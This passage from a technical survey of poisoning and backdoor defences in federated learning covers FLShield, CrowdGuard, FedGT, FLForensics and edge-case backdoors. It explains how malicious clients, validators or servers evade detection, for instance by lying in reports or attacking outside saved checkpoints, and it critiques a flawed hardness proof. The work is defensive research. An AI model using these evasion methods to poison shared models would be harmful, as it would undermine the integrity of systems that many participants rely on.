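| What validators measure | Malicious representative models accepted | Recall on the source class |
|---|---|---|
| Change in loss per class | 0% | 88.66% |
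| Change in accuracy per class | 26% | 25.34% |

Counting errors was not enough to reliably detect label flipping, even though this attack should show up most clearly in error counts. As with the distributed backdoor, a single client's update may lower the model's confidence in the correct class without changing many of its predictions.

Taking the worst class also makes the noise in accuracy more of a problem. Suppose that 20 validators each test 30 images per class, giving the server results for 600 images of each class, and that an honest update changes 4% of the predictions at random. The standard deviation of the change in a class's accuracy is then 0.8 points. The lowest of ten such results will on average be about 1.3 points below zero, so an honest model will usually appear to have damaged some class. A malicious model that really lowers accuracy on one class by a point is hard to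 distinguish from an honest one.

The recall of 25.34% is harder to explain. Accepting a quarter of the malicious models should do less damage than accepting all of them, as plain averaging does, but plain averaging had a recall of 50.7% in the main tests. The results may come from different runs, and Kabir and colleagues warn that recall depends on many things besides the defence. The share of malicious models accepted is better evidence, and the loss also does better on that measure.

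Counted errors did work for BaFFLe, partly because its attacker used model replacement, which changes far more predictions than one client's ordinary update. BaFFLe's comparison is also easier than FLShield's. Averaging cancels many of the differences between honest clients, so successive global models in a well-advanced training run make similar mistakes, and a sudden change stands out. FLShield has to compare models from the same round, which differ more because their training data differ. Kabir and colleagues claim that BaFFLe, like Zhao and colleagues' defence, misses targeted attacks that preserve overall performance. This is too sweeping as a description of the methods, since both check each class separately, but an attack that changes few labels in any class could evade both.

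FLShield works only for classification because its score needs classes, but clients can also use loss to test one another's models on tasks without class labels. In *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics* (2025), clients jointly train a model that predicts how long aircraft engines will last. They measure the loss of one another's models on their own validation data, and the server gives more weight to models with lower loss. The method is meant to limit the harm from faulty sensors, not to stop attackers, so it isn't designed to handle clients that deliberately misreport losses.

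### How FLShield handles lying validators

FLShield can detect false reports only if the honest ones agree. Reporting each class separately helps, because a validator with many pictures of shirts then has no extra influence on the result for coats. On Fashion-MNIST, Kabir and colleagues gave each client a main class that made up half its data. Reports from clients with the same main class differed by 0.0126 on average, and reports from clients with different main classes by 0.0128, so uneven data barely affected how closely the reports agreed.

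Part of this agreement may be artificial. Each client had 600 images and reserved 30% for validation, which left about ten validation images for each class other than its main one. That is at the minimum, so many validators probably left classes blank. Filling those gaps from other validators' reports would make the reports more alike.

To test the defence, Kabir and colleagues designed two attacks by malicious validators who know how FLShield works and can estimate the honest reports. In the first, the validators use gradient descent to find reports that raise the scores of malicious models and lower those of honest ones, while staying close to the average honest report. In the second, they start from truthful results and change them as little as possible, just enough to push malicious models into the top half. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10:

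| Measure | Version | Truthful reports | Optimised lies | Small lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall under label flipping | Cluster | 81.1 | 83.1 | 81.6 |
| Recall under label flipping | One-to-one | 83.6 | 84.8 | 83.7 |
| Backdoor accuracy | Cluster | 1.73 | 1.72 | 2.47 |
| Backdoor accuracy | One-to-one | 1.69 | 1.48 | 1.87 |

The lies had almost no effect on the final model. The largest change was in the cluster version under the backdoor attack, where small lies cut detection of malicious updates from 100% to 90%. Too few malicious updates got through for the backdoor to work.

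The outlier removal is essential. Without it, small lies reduced recall on the source class to 15.7%, and the server rejected only 10% of the malicious updates while keeping 26.7% of the honest ones. In a round with 25 clients, that means it kept nine of the ten malicious models and four of the 15 honest ones, which raised the malicious share from 40% to 69%.

In the earlier ranking example, suppose that two honest validators report −0.10 and −0.08 for model C on dogs, and a malicious one reports +0.25. The average is about +0.02, which puts C ahead of B and into the top half. If the server removes the malicious report, the average falls back to −0.09. Three outlier detectors gave the same detection rates: an ellipse fitted around the bulk of the reports, an isolation forest (which looks for points that random splits separate quickly), and the Local Outlier Factor.

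All of these detectors assume that most validators are honest, because otherwise the honest reports become the outliers. Even when most clients are honest, most of the validators in a given round may not be. If 40% of a large population is malicious and the server draws 25 validators at random, most of them will be malicious in about 15% of rounds. If 20% is malicious, the chance is 0.04%. The perfect detection rates suggest that such draws rarely or never occurred in the experiments.

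FLShield doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation because the server has to compare individual updates. Kabir and colleagues propose that each client split its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original, and send one to each of two servers. The servers can then work together to make the blends without either seeing an update. This protects the updates only if the two servers don't collude.

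### Looking inside the network with CrowdGuard

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without changing the predicted labels of ordinary images. Rieger and colleagues argue that the backdoor must still change the activity of some neurons in the hidden layers, which process the image before the final prediction. CrowdGuard's validators therefore compare the outputs of every layer. This gives them more information than error counts or even the loss, but it still requires running the models on real data.

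Each validator runs the global model and all the local models, including its own, on its examples. For each local model and layer, it measures how far the output is from the global model's output, and compares this distance with the one for its own model:

Ratio = (distance for the tested model) / (distance for the validator's own model)

It subtracts 1 from the ratio and squares the result, keeping the original sign. For example, if the validator's own model has a distance of 2.0 in some layer, another honest model 2.2 and a backdoored model 3.0, the ratios are 1.1 and 1.5, and the scores are 0.01 and 0.25. The backdoored model's distance is about a third larger than the other honest model's, but its score is 25 times as large.

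The validator averages these scores over the examples in each class and condenses them into one number per model. It does this separately for Euclidean distance, which is sensitive to the size of a change, and cosine distance, which is sensitive to its direction. If no model has been poisoned, the numbers should be distributed similarly above and below their median. The validator uses statistical tests to check whether the two sides differ in mean, variance or overall distribution, and also looks for individual outliers. If it finds a significant difference, it divides the models into two clusters, removes the smaller one and repeats the tests on the rest, so it can find several different backdoors one after another. The tests use a significance level of 0.01. Compared with the usual 0.05, this should cause fewer false alarms and more misses, although Rieger and colleagues describe the opposite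 effect.

Each validator then sends the server a vote on every model. CrowdGuard's server compares the validators' complete sets of votes. It divides the validators into two clusters, discards the smaller one, and adopts the most common set of votes among the rest. A few mistakes by honest validators matter little as long as most validators are honest and enough of them submit identical votes. In a plain majority vote, a few mistakes could change the result if nearly half the voters were malicious. With 11 honest and nine malicious voters, for example, two honest voters who wrongly accepted the same poisoned model would let it pass by 11 votes to nine.

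### Secure enclaves and CrowdGuard's results

CrowdGuard sends out unblended local models, so it needs another way to protect the data they were trained on. Validators run the tests inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. Before sending a model, the server checks remotely that the environment is running the right program. The server does its own work in such an environment too, so clients don't have to trust the server's operator.

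The hardware keeps the models secret, but a malicious client can influence the program's vote by giving it false validation data. The server therefore still needs the clustering step.

In the main test on CIFAR-10, nine of 20 clients planted a backdoor while keeping their models close to honest ones. CrowdGuard reduced backdoor accuracy from 80% without a defence to 0%, and the server correctly classified every model. Rieger and colleagues report equally perfect results for label flipping, two untargeted attacks, and rounds with 100 clients of whom 49 were malicious. The method also identified four malicious clients among ten who each had images of a different class. It failed only in the first round of training from random parameters, when it accepted every model, but no working backdoor resulted.

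These results are impressive, but the experiments are narrower than the range of settings suggests, because the comparison of defences covers only one round. Each client also had 2,560 images, so 100 clients would have needed 256,000, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The same images must have appeared in several clients' datasets, and this unusual overlap may have made it easier for validators to judge one another's models.

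The attacker in the main test adapted to the defence, and Rieger and colleagues also tested another that imitated the hidden-layer outputs of an honest model. It could imitate them only on its own data, not on the validators' data, and imitating them too closely weakened the backdoor.

In a separate test, BaFFLe failed, with a backdoor accuracy of 80%. It had 30 clean rounds to build a history, but the test started at round 100, when the model was still changing quickly. Andreina and colleagues waited until about round 500, so the result is better evidence about using BaFFLe too early than about its performance on a stable model.

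CrowdGuard's main limitations are the computation and hardware it requires. Validating 20 models took 29.5 seconds on average inside the secure environment and 12.8 seconds on an ordinary graphics processor. If every client tests every model, 20 clients perform 400 tests per round, and 1,000 clients would perform a million. The computation may be acceptable for a few hospitals with powerful computers, the setting Rieger and colleagues mainly have in mind. Many phones have suitable hardware, but the manufacturers restrict its use. The server could choose only some clients as validators, but most of them might then not be honest.

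### Reports that others can check

Validators can lie in all of these systems because nobody else can see the data behind their reports. *PoCQ* avoids the problem by having participants publish evidence that others can recompute. Anyone who repeats the calculation can then catch a participant who falsely accuses an honest one. This works because the evidence concerns the models' parameters and requires no private test data. For the same reason, it cannot show which examples a model gets wrong.

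Another solution is to use public data. In *FIDELIS* (2025), each client proposes a judge model, which uses an isolation forest to detect poisoned updates. The clients test the proposed judges on a public dataset, vote on each one, and agree on a single judge to examine every update. Since all clients use the same judge, none can blame a false result on its own unusual data. But the approach needs a public dataset that resembles the private ones.

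*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) still relies on private reports. A sample of clients reports the global model's loss, and the server returns to an earlier model if the average has risen too far. Suppose the last approved loss was 0.50 and the server tolerates an increase of 20%, to 0.60. If nine clients truthfully report 0.50 and one falsely reports 2.00, the average is 0.65, and the server discards a good model. The published algorithm also chooses the clients with the highest reported losses for the next round of training, so the same lie could help an attacker take part. The server keeps a reputation score for each client, but after a rejected round it lowers the scores of those who trained the model, not those who tested it.

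*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) goes back to accuracy, measured on a shared set of 1,000 examples. The method adds each update to the global model separately, records the change in accuracy g, and compares it with the changes from the other updates in the same round:

Score = (g − median of all changes) / (1.4826 × median distance from that median)

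The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the changes follow a normal distribution. If five updates change accuracy by +0.4, +0.2, 0, −0.3 and −3.0 percentage points, the median is 0 and the median distance from it is 0.3, so the last two updates score −0.7 and −6.7. Rejecting every update that lowers accuracy would exclude both, but only the last has an unusually low score. This comparison is fairer to honest clients with unusual data, but it uses overall accuracy. If the 1,000 examples include 100 dogs and an update makes the model mislabel five more of them, accuracy falls by only 0.5 points. In this round, that update would score −1.1, not far below the honest client's −0.7.

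## Finding who caused the wrong predictions

When a global model starts to label horses as deer, a defender can measure the errors, but any client in the training round could have caused them. The server can narrow down which clients are responsible by testing groups of clients, or by searching stored updates for the clients that pushed the model towards a particular mistake. Clients may also have reason to suspect that the server caused the errors.

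### Testing clients in overlapping groups

Group testing finds a few infected people in a large population without testing everyone separately. A laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests the mixture, and a negative result clears all of them. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies this to federated learning. The server places the clients in overlapping groups and runs secure aggregation within each group, so it sees each group's combined model but no client's individual model. It tests the combined models, and a decoder works out which clients, if malicious, would best explain the results.

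Suppose six clients, A to F, form four groups of three, and each client belongs to two groups. If the tests make no mistakes, the results are:

| Group | Members | Only A malicious | A and B malicious | A and F malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | A, D, E | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | B, D, F | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 4 | C, E, F | Passes | Passes | Fails |

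If only A is malicious, groups 3 and 4 pass and the server can clear the other five clients, so four tests are enough to identify one attacker among six. If A and B are both malicious, only group 4 passes. The server can then clear C, E and F, but it cannot tell which two of A, B and D are malicious, or whether all three are. If A and F are malicious, every group fails and the server cannot clear any client.

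Real tests can be wrong, so the decoder works with probabilities. Xhemrishi and colleagues assume that each test is wrong 5% of the time. Suppose only group 1 fails. One malicious client would make two groups fail, so if A is the only attacker, one test must be wrong. One test must also be wrong if nobody is malicious. The observed results have a probability of 0.95³ × 0.05, or 4.3%, under either explanation. If each client has a one-in-six chance of being malicious, A is five times as likely to be honest as malicious, so the decoder treats group 1's failure as a probable false alarm.

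The decoder has two versions. The counting version estimates the number of malicious clients from the number of groups that pass, then removes that many clients, starting with the most suspicious. The threshold version removes every client whose odds of being honest fall below a threshold that balances missed attackers against false accusations.

### How the server tests a group

In FedGT, the server tests each group's model on 100 validation examples, measuring recall on the source class to detect label flipping or accuracy to detect an untargeted attack. It also summarises the weights in the model's last layer as a single number, so the test uses the model's parameters as well as its errors. The server then clusters the groups by these two numbers, passes the cluster with the best average performance, and fails the rest.

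This rule always passes at least one group, even if every group contains an attacker. When A and F are malicious, each of the four groups contains exactly one malicious client, so the groups' models may be similar enough to form a single cluster. The server would then pass all four groups and remove no clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest that the server could announce the groups to clients in advance for transparency, but this would help an attacker that controls several clients choose which of them should attack.

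The validation set is also small, so with ten classes, recall on the source class depends on about ten images. In the experiments, the server knew which class to check. When it doesn't, Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest monitoring recall on every class, but this would create more opportunities for false alarms.

### FedGT's results

In the main experiments, the server divided 15 clients into eight groups of four and tested them only once, early in training. The malicious clients relabelled horses as deer in CIFAR-10. The table compares FedGT with plain averaging, with an ideal server that knows the attackers, and with robust federated aggregation (RFA), which combines updates by an approximate geometric median and doesn't identify anyone. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then main accuracy, in percent:

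| Malicious clients | Ideal server | Plain averaging | RFA | FedGT, counting | FedGT, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 / 81.7 | 5.7 / 81.5 | 5.4 / 81.7 | 4.8 / 81.1 | 4.4 / 80.4 |
| 3 | 3.6 / 81.1 | 17.6 / 80.1 | 11.1 / 81.0 | 4.3 / 80.8 | 4.9 / 79.0 |
| 5 | 3.7 / 80.5 | 38.4 / 78.1 | 25.2 / 79.7 | 18.6 / 79.5 | 5.3 / 76.5 |

With five attackers among the 15 clients, the threshold version almost eliminated the attack, but main accuracy was lower than without a defence, probably because the server also removed honest clients. The counting version kept accuracy higher but stopped less of the attack. A random group of four clients has only a 15% chance of containing no attacker, so on average only about one of the eight groups is clean, which leaves little evidence for estimating the number of attackers.

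FedGT had less of an advantage against an untargeted attack in which malicious clients shifted every label by one. With five attackers, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 49.1% under plain averaging, 71.7% with the counting version and 76.8% with the threshold version, but 78.5% with RFA.

Xhemrishi and colleagues also tested 30 clients, six of them malicious, in 12 groups of six. On average, between two and three of the 12 groups (about 23%) should contain no malicious clients. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the threshold version came very close to the ideal server under label flipping and did better than RFA. Under the untargeted attack, all three performed similarly. These results are encouraging, but both datasets were divided evenly among the clients, which makes a poisoned group easier to recognise.

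Uneven data make it harder to assign blame. ISIC2019 is a collection of skin images from several imaging systems. When malicious clients relabelled melanomas as moles, 20% of the group tests on this dataset gave the wrong result, compared with 9% on CIFAR-10. Even when no client was malicious, the threshold version lowered the share of melanomas labelled as moles, a dangerous mistake, from 25.9% to 15.9%. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that such results occur because the method removes honest clients whose data bias the model. Removing them also lowered balanced accuracy, the average recall over all classes, from 63.3% to 60.7%. A failed group test therefore suggests that a client's contribution is harmful, but doesn't show that the client is dishonest.

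Testing only once is another weakness, because a malicious client can train honestly until the test is over. The server can repeat the test, but each test round needs about twice as much communication as ordinary secure aggregation. *SMTFL* (2025) describes a related method that gathers evidence over many rounds. The server scores groups of three clients by their combined effect on the global model, then puts the members of a suspicious group into different groups in later rounds. This lets the server clear an honest client that shared a group with an attacker.

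### What group testing costs in privacy

In the example, the server sees four sums of three models instead of the single sum of six that full secure aggregation would reveal. Because the groups overlap, it can combine the four sums to learn more:

(A + B + C) + (A + D + E) − (B + D + F) − (C + E + F) = 2A − 2F

The server now has the difference between two clients' models, even though every group had at least three members. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that privacy depends on the smallest number of clients that can remain in any such combination. Here that number is two, so the privacy is the same as in secure aggregation with only two clients. For their experiments, they chose groups that raised the number to four with 15 clients and six with 30.

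The privacy proof covers only the group models. After the test, the server also gets the sum of the models it keeps. In the six-client example, the four group sums add up to twice the sum of all six clients' models. If the server removes only A, it can halve that total, subtract the sum of the other five models, and recover A's model exactly. That may not matter if A is an attacker, but an honest client that the test wrongly flags also loses its privacy.

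### Tracing one mistake back to its source

FedGT looks for attackers during training, but a backdoor may be discovered only after the model is in use. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposes FLForensics for such cases. FLForensics starts with one input that the finished model has misclassified and searches stored training records for the clients responsible, using each client's updates as evidence.

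During training, the server saves the global model and every client's update at regular checkpoints, such as every tenth round. For a misclassified input x with the wrong label y, it later gives each client i an influence score:

sᵢ = −Σ αₜ ∇L(x, y; Gₜ) · uᵢₜ

The sum runs over the checkpoints t in which the client took part. Gₜ is the global model at that checkpoint, uᵢₜ is the client's update and αₜ is the learning rate. L is the loss for the wrong label, so a lower loss means the model is more likely to make this mistake. Its gradient, ∇L, points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. A client therefore gets a positive score if its updates mostly pushed the model towards the mistake.

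Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient at one checkpoint is (−2, 1), and the learning rate is 1. A client with the update (0.8, −0.6) gets a score of 2.2, which means it made the mistake more likely. A client with the update (−0.6, 0.8) gets −2.0, so it made the mistake less likely.

If the server uses this score alone, it can blame honest clients. When the model mistakes a car for a bird, a client with many pictures of birds may have a high score because its updates make the model more likely to label any image as a bird. The server therefore computes a second score, s′, with the same label but a different input, such as an image of random noise. An honest client with many bird pictures should score highly on both inputs, while an attacker should score highly only on the misclassified one.

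The server next clusters the clients by their two scores and keeps the clusters whose average s is positive. For each of these, it divides the average s′ by the average s. It accuses a cluster if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining clients together. With 100 clients, the scores might be:

| Clients | Number | Average s | Average s′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 20 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
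| Honest, many birds | 10 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Other honest clients | 70 | −1.0 | −1.0 | – |

The server first drops the 70 clients with negative scores. The other 30 have an overall ratio of 54/140, or 0.39, so the server flags the 20 malicious clients but does not flag the 10 with many birds.

An alternative is to remove the effect of each client's data from the finished model and check whether the mistake disappears. *UTrace* (2024) describes a method called Camel that does this, and notes that it works well for one malicious data owner but less well when several share the poisoned data. Detectors that leave out one client at a time have the same weakness.

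### Telling an attack from an ordinary mistake

Every model makes some mistakes even when it hasn't been poisoned. FLForensics would still flag some clients for these mistakes, because the overall ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so at least one cluster's ratio is always at or below it. In one of Jia and colleagues' tests, the attacker's trigger was too small to work, and FLForensics flagged ten honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones.

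The server should therefore first check whether the input was part of an attack. If the two scores are similar in every suspicious cluster, the clients treated the misclassified input much like random noise, which suggests an ordinary mistake. Jia and colleagues classify a mistake as ordinary if the ratio of the two scores is between 0.2 and 5 in every suspicious cluster. In the example, the malicious cluster's ratio of 0.1 is outside this range, so the server would go on to identify the malicious clients.

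This check correctly classified 96% of 50 attacked inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary mistakes. In practice, ordinary mistakes may be far more common than attacked inputs. If users report 1,000 mistakes and only ten come from an attack, the check would flag about ten attacked inputs and 20 ordinary mistakes. About two-thirds of the resulting investigations would be into errors that no attacker caused.

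### How reliably FLForensics identifies clients

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on five datasets with 20% of the clients malicious. They used two backdoor attacks with triggers and one with unusual natural inputs. In all 15 combinations, the method correctly classified between 95% and 100% of the clients. On CIFAR-10 under a trigger attack, the server accused ten of the 80 honest clients when it used only the first score, but made no errors when it used both.

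The method also worked well with many attackers and with uneven data. With 40 malicious clients out of 100, it missed two and flagged no honest ones. With the most uneven data tested, it missed three of 20 malicious clients. In one experiment, retraining the model without the flagged clients reduced backdoor accuracy from 17.4% to 5.6%.

Jia and colleagues prove that a malicious client's s′ − s is never larger than an honest client's. The proof assumes that the loss changes linearly near the global model, that all clients take part in every checkpoint, and that the second input is a real example of the target class. It also assumes that at every checkpoint, each malicious update favours the attacker's mistake at least as much as any honest update does. Even then, the scores could be equal, and the proof doesn't guarantee that clustering will separate malicious clients from honest ones. By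 default, the experiments used random noise as the second input, which the proof doesn't cover.

An attacker can violate the last assumption by poisoning only some rounds. When each malicious client had a 20% chance of attacking in each round, FLForensics missed seven of the 20 malicious clients, but backdoor accuracy also fell to 20%. Jia and colleagues conclude that evading the method makes the attack less effective.

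They reach the same conclusion from attacks at fixed intervals of two, five or ten rounds, but these tests may favour the defence. The server saved every tenth round, so every saved round was poisoned if both schedules started together. An attacker that knew the schedule could behave honestly in every tenth round and attack in the other nine, leaving no direct evidence in the records. None of the reported tests includes this attack. The server could make this attack harder by choosing the checkpoints at random and keeping them secret.

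### The cost of keeping records

For CIFAR-10, saving 150 checkpoints from each of 100 clients took 15.22 GB. Fifty gave equally perfect results and should need only about 5 GB, while ten led to three false accusations. The model was small, at about 1 MB. With a 10 MB model, 150 checkpoints would take about 150 GB, and a large language model would need far more.

FLForensics gives clients less privacy than FedGT does, because the server has to see every client's update separately and keep it after training. FLForensics therefore doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that methods for tracing poisoning in federated learning typically assume such information is stored. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that someone who breaks into the server after training could steal the records.

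FLForensics also fails against untargeted attacks, because it depends on a contrast between the attacked input and others, and an untargeted attack affects all inputs. It also requires someone to notice the misclassified input first. Jia and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could submit an input made to mislead the investigation, perhaps to incriminate an honest client.

### When the server is the suspect

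Both methods rely on an honest server, but a server can also manipulate the model. El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini (2025), in *Poison to Detect*, consider a server that returns the proper global model to most clients but sends one client a model built only from that client's own updates. Over several rounds, this model overfits the client's data, which makes it easier for the server to tell which examples the client trained on.

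El Mestari and colleagues measured this risk by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification of the training examples. The attack raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.70 on MNIST, and from 0.75 to 0.97 on PATHMNIST, a set of medical tissue images.

With plain averaging and one targeted client, the server sends back that client's own model, which the client could recognise by comparing the parameters. This comparison becomes unreliable if the server uses a more complex rule, such as Adam, which adjusts each step according to previous ones. El Mestari and colleagues therefore propose three tests in which the client plants a signal in its own model. An honest server should dilute the signal by averaging it with other clients' updates:

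- **Flipped labels.** The client relabels some images from its rarest class and trains on them. It measures how often its local model gives these false labels, then subtracts the rate for the model it receives. If the rates are 90% and 10%, the difference is 80 points, which suggests honest averaging. If the second rate is 88%, the server has barely diluted the client's model.
- **A trigger.** The client plants a small backdoor and counts how often the received model responds to it. With ten classes and 50 test images, chance alone would produce ten or more responses less than 5% of the time, so the client could treat ten as suspicious.
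- **A fingerprint.** The client adds a small secret vector to its update and checks how strongly the vector remains in the model it receives. This test examines parameters and requires no predictions.

The first two tests use wrong predictions that the client caused deliberately, so it knows exactly which errors to look for. A defender looking for someone else's backdoor doesn't have that information.

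### How well clients can detect manipulation

In the first experiments, five clients trained together and the server targeted one of them. The flipped-label and fingerprint tests raised an alarm in the first round on all five datasets, and the trigger test did so by the second. But early alarms mean little if the tests also accuse honest servers. The table gives false positive rates, calculated from the reported accuracy and recall on the assumption that half of the cases were honest, which fits the reported precision:

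| Dataset | Flipped labels | Trigger | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 16% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59% | 93% | 0% |
| PATHMNIST | 6% | 74% | 0% |
| EUROSAT (satellite images) | 32% | 70% | 0% |

The tests detected at least 90% of the manipulated cases, but on CIFAR-10 the flipped-label test also raised an alarm in nearly every honest case. El Mestari and colleagues report accuracies of 95% to 98% for the trigger test at the best thresholds, but a client that has never seen a dishonest server would have difficulty finding those thresholds.

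Targeting several clients at once makes detection harder, because the server averages their models, which weakens each signal. With three of seven clients targeted, the fingerprint test worked only on MNIST, and only from the eighth round. The flipped-label test still raised an alarm in the first round on four datasets, but took ten rounds on PATHMNIST.

A client with unusual data may also suspect an honest server. If no other client has similar images, averaging does not correct the false labels, so they remain as they would under manipulation. El Mestari and colleagues suggest that a real attack causes a more abrupt change.

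The tests reduce accuracy only slightly when few clients use them. Accuracy on PATHMNIST fell by about two points when ten of 20 clients relabelled 35% of their rarest class, but relabelling 10% had almost no effect. A bigger problem is that the flipped-label and trigger tests are themselves small poisoning attacks, so a server that filters out suspicious updates may exclude the clients who are checking whether it is honest.

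El Mestari and colleagues assume that clients cannot communicate with each other. If they could, they might compare checksums of the models they receive, since an honest server sends everyone the same one. Secure aggregation based on pairwise masks also prevents the attack, because the server cannot unmask the updates of only some participants. FedGT partly removes this protection by letting the server combine the updates of small groups. A dishonest server could send a group's combined model back to its members as if it were the global model.

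## Attacks that leave the measured errors unchanged

A test for wrong predictions counts mistakes only on the examples the tester has. If none of those examples triggers a backdoor and the model's other predictions stay the same, the error counts don't change.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, designed "edge-case backdoors" for natural inputs too rare to appear in ordinary training or test data. One makes an image classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 has thousands of airplane images, but none shows a Southwest plane. Another makes a digit classifier read sevens from old Swedish church records as ones, and a third makes a sentiment classifier mark favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

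### How many test examples a rare input requires

Wang and colleagues define an edge-case set as one in which each input has a probability of at most some small p. This excludes almost no images, since any particular image is extremely improbable. A tester needs to know the combined probability of all the inputs that trigger the backdoor, so from here on p denotes that combined probability.

If the tester draws m examples independently, each has a probability of 1 − p of missing the backdoor inputs, so:

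Chance that all m examples miss = (1 − p)ᵐ

For p = 0.0001 and m = 1,000, this is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Other cases are:

| Frequency of backdoor inputs | 100 test examples | 1,000 test examples | 10,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a fraction p of inputs are backdoor inputs, the tester needs about 3/p examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one. For p = 0.0001, that is 30,000 examples, half of all the images in CIFAR-10. A test of that size would produce only three extra errors on average, too few for any detector to distinguish from chance.

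Dividing the test among validators doesn't help. Ten validators with 100 examples each have 1,000 in total, so there is still a 90% chance that none of them has a backdoor input. If five validators must object before the server rejects a model, as in BaFFLe, the chance that at least five have a backdoor input is about one in 40 million.

Uneven data make a miss slightly more likely. Suppose only one client in 100 holds backdoor inputs, and they make up 1% of its data. The overall frequency is still one in 10,000, but the chance that all ten validators miss rises from 90% to 94%. A validator that holds such inputs would probably have at least one among its 100 examples, so the server's choice of validators matters.

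### Whether ordinary predictions stay the same

BaFFLe recognised attacks by their side effects on ordinary images, so a detector may not need the backdoor inputs. To evade such a detector, the Southwest backdoor would also have to leave the model's predictions for other airplanes and trucks largely unchanged.

Wang and colleagues had their attackers train for accuracy on ordinary inputs as well as on the backdoor. They report that the attacks worked when only 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious, and that carefully tuned versions got past all five defences they tried. One defence limited the length of updates, three combined updates using Krum, a variant of Krum, or RFA, and one added noise to the global model. None ran the model on test inputs, so the experiments don't show whether counting errors by class would have revealed the attacks.

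The same paper proves that a backdoor can, under certain conditions, leave the model's output on a list of ordinary examples exactly as it was. The proof uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. If such an alteration exists for every rare input, the attacker can produce the same mistakes by changing the weights W of a single layer instead. The change Δ has to satisfy:

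Δh(x) = 0, for every ordinary example x on the list

Δh(x) = We(x), for every rare example x

Here h(x) is the layer's input when the network processes x, and e(x) is how the adversarial alteration would have changed that input. The first condition keeps the layer's output the same for the ordinary examples, so everything computed from it, including the predicted label, the confidence and the loss, also stays the same. Measuring the loss on these examples would therefore not reveal the backdoor.

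The theorem also suggests why rare inputs suit an attacker. Subtracting the two conditions gives a minimum size for the change:

‖Δ‖ ≥ ‖We(x)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

In this formula, x is a rare example and x′ is an ordinary one. The more similarly the network represents the two, the more the attacker has to change the weights.

The conditions are demanding, though. The proof covers fully connected networks and requires the vectors h(x) for all the listed examples to be linearly independent, so none can be a weighted sum of the others. A layer with 512 inputs can satisfy this for at most 512 examples. The last layers of the network that Wang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 are that size, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A backdoor may still exist when the condition fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The theorem also guarantees nothing about images that aren't on the attacker's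 list, a difficulty the attacker also had in BaFFLe's adaptive test.

### What the hardness results prove

Wang and colleagues also argue that finding a backdoor is computationally hard. They suppose that a defender has a network f and a function g that gives the correct output for every input, and prove that deciding whether f equals g everywhere is NP-hard. An efficient method for solving this problem would also solve a large family of problems for which no efficient method is known.

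The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives. From any such list, Wang and colleagues build a network f with n inputs between 0 and 1. If no choice satisfies all the conditions, f is zero everywhere. If some choice does, f equals 1 when each true variable is set to 1 and each false one to 0. Deciding whether f equals a network g that is zero everywhere therefore solves the original problem. The proof is sound. For 30 variables with only one solution, trying the combinations one by one could take over a billion tests.

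But this worst-case result only rules out an efficient method that works for every possible network, assuming that 3-SAT has no efficient algorithm. Networks built from logic problems may be much harder to check than trained ones. The test is also stricter than a defender needs, because a single wrong prediction anywhere makes f differ from g, so practically every real model would fail, poisoned or not. A defender wants to know whether errors are more frequent than expected, or differently distributed, and can estimate this by sampling. Detecting a rare backdoor this way takes many samples, as the 3/p calculation shows.

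The second hardness result is meant to show that a backdoor can hide in an extremely small region. As printed, its proof is wrong. Let M(x) be the average of n inputs, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The proof uses two networks with one neuron each:

f(x) = max(M(x) − 1, 0)

g(x) = max(M(x) − ½, 0)

An average of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1, so f is always zero. The networks differ wherever M(x) is above one half, and the paper claims that this region has a probability of at most exp(−n/2). Its actual probability is one half, because replacing every input xᵢ with 1 − xᵢ turns an average above one half into one below it, so the two sides are equally likely. A random test would find a difference about half the time. The full proof in the appendix repeats the mistake.

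The paper cites Hoeffding's inequality, which for these inputs is:

Pr[M(x) ≥ ½ + t] ≤ exp(−2nt²)

With a threshold of one half, t is zero and the bound is 1, which any probability satisfies. The claimed bound of exp(−n/2) requires t = ½, but that means a threshold of 1, which makes the two networks identical. A threshold of three quarters repairs the proof. With g(x) = max(M(x) − ¾, 0), t is ¼ and the probability is at most exp(−n/8). This is less than four in a million for 100 inputs, and about 10⁻¹⁶⁷ for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. The networks still differ when every input is 1, since f is then 0 and g is ¼. Outside the small region where they differ, both networks and their gradients are zero, so a gradient-based search that starts there has no direction to follow.

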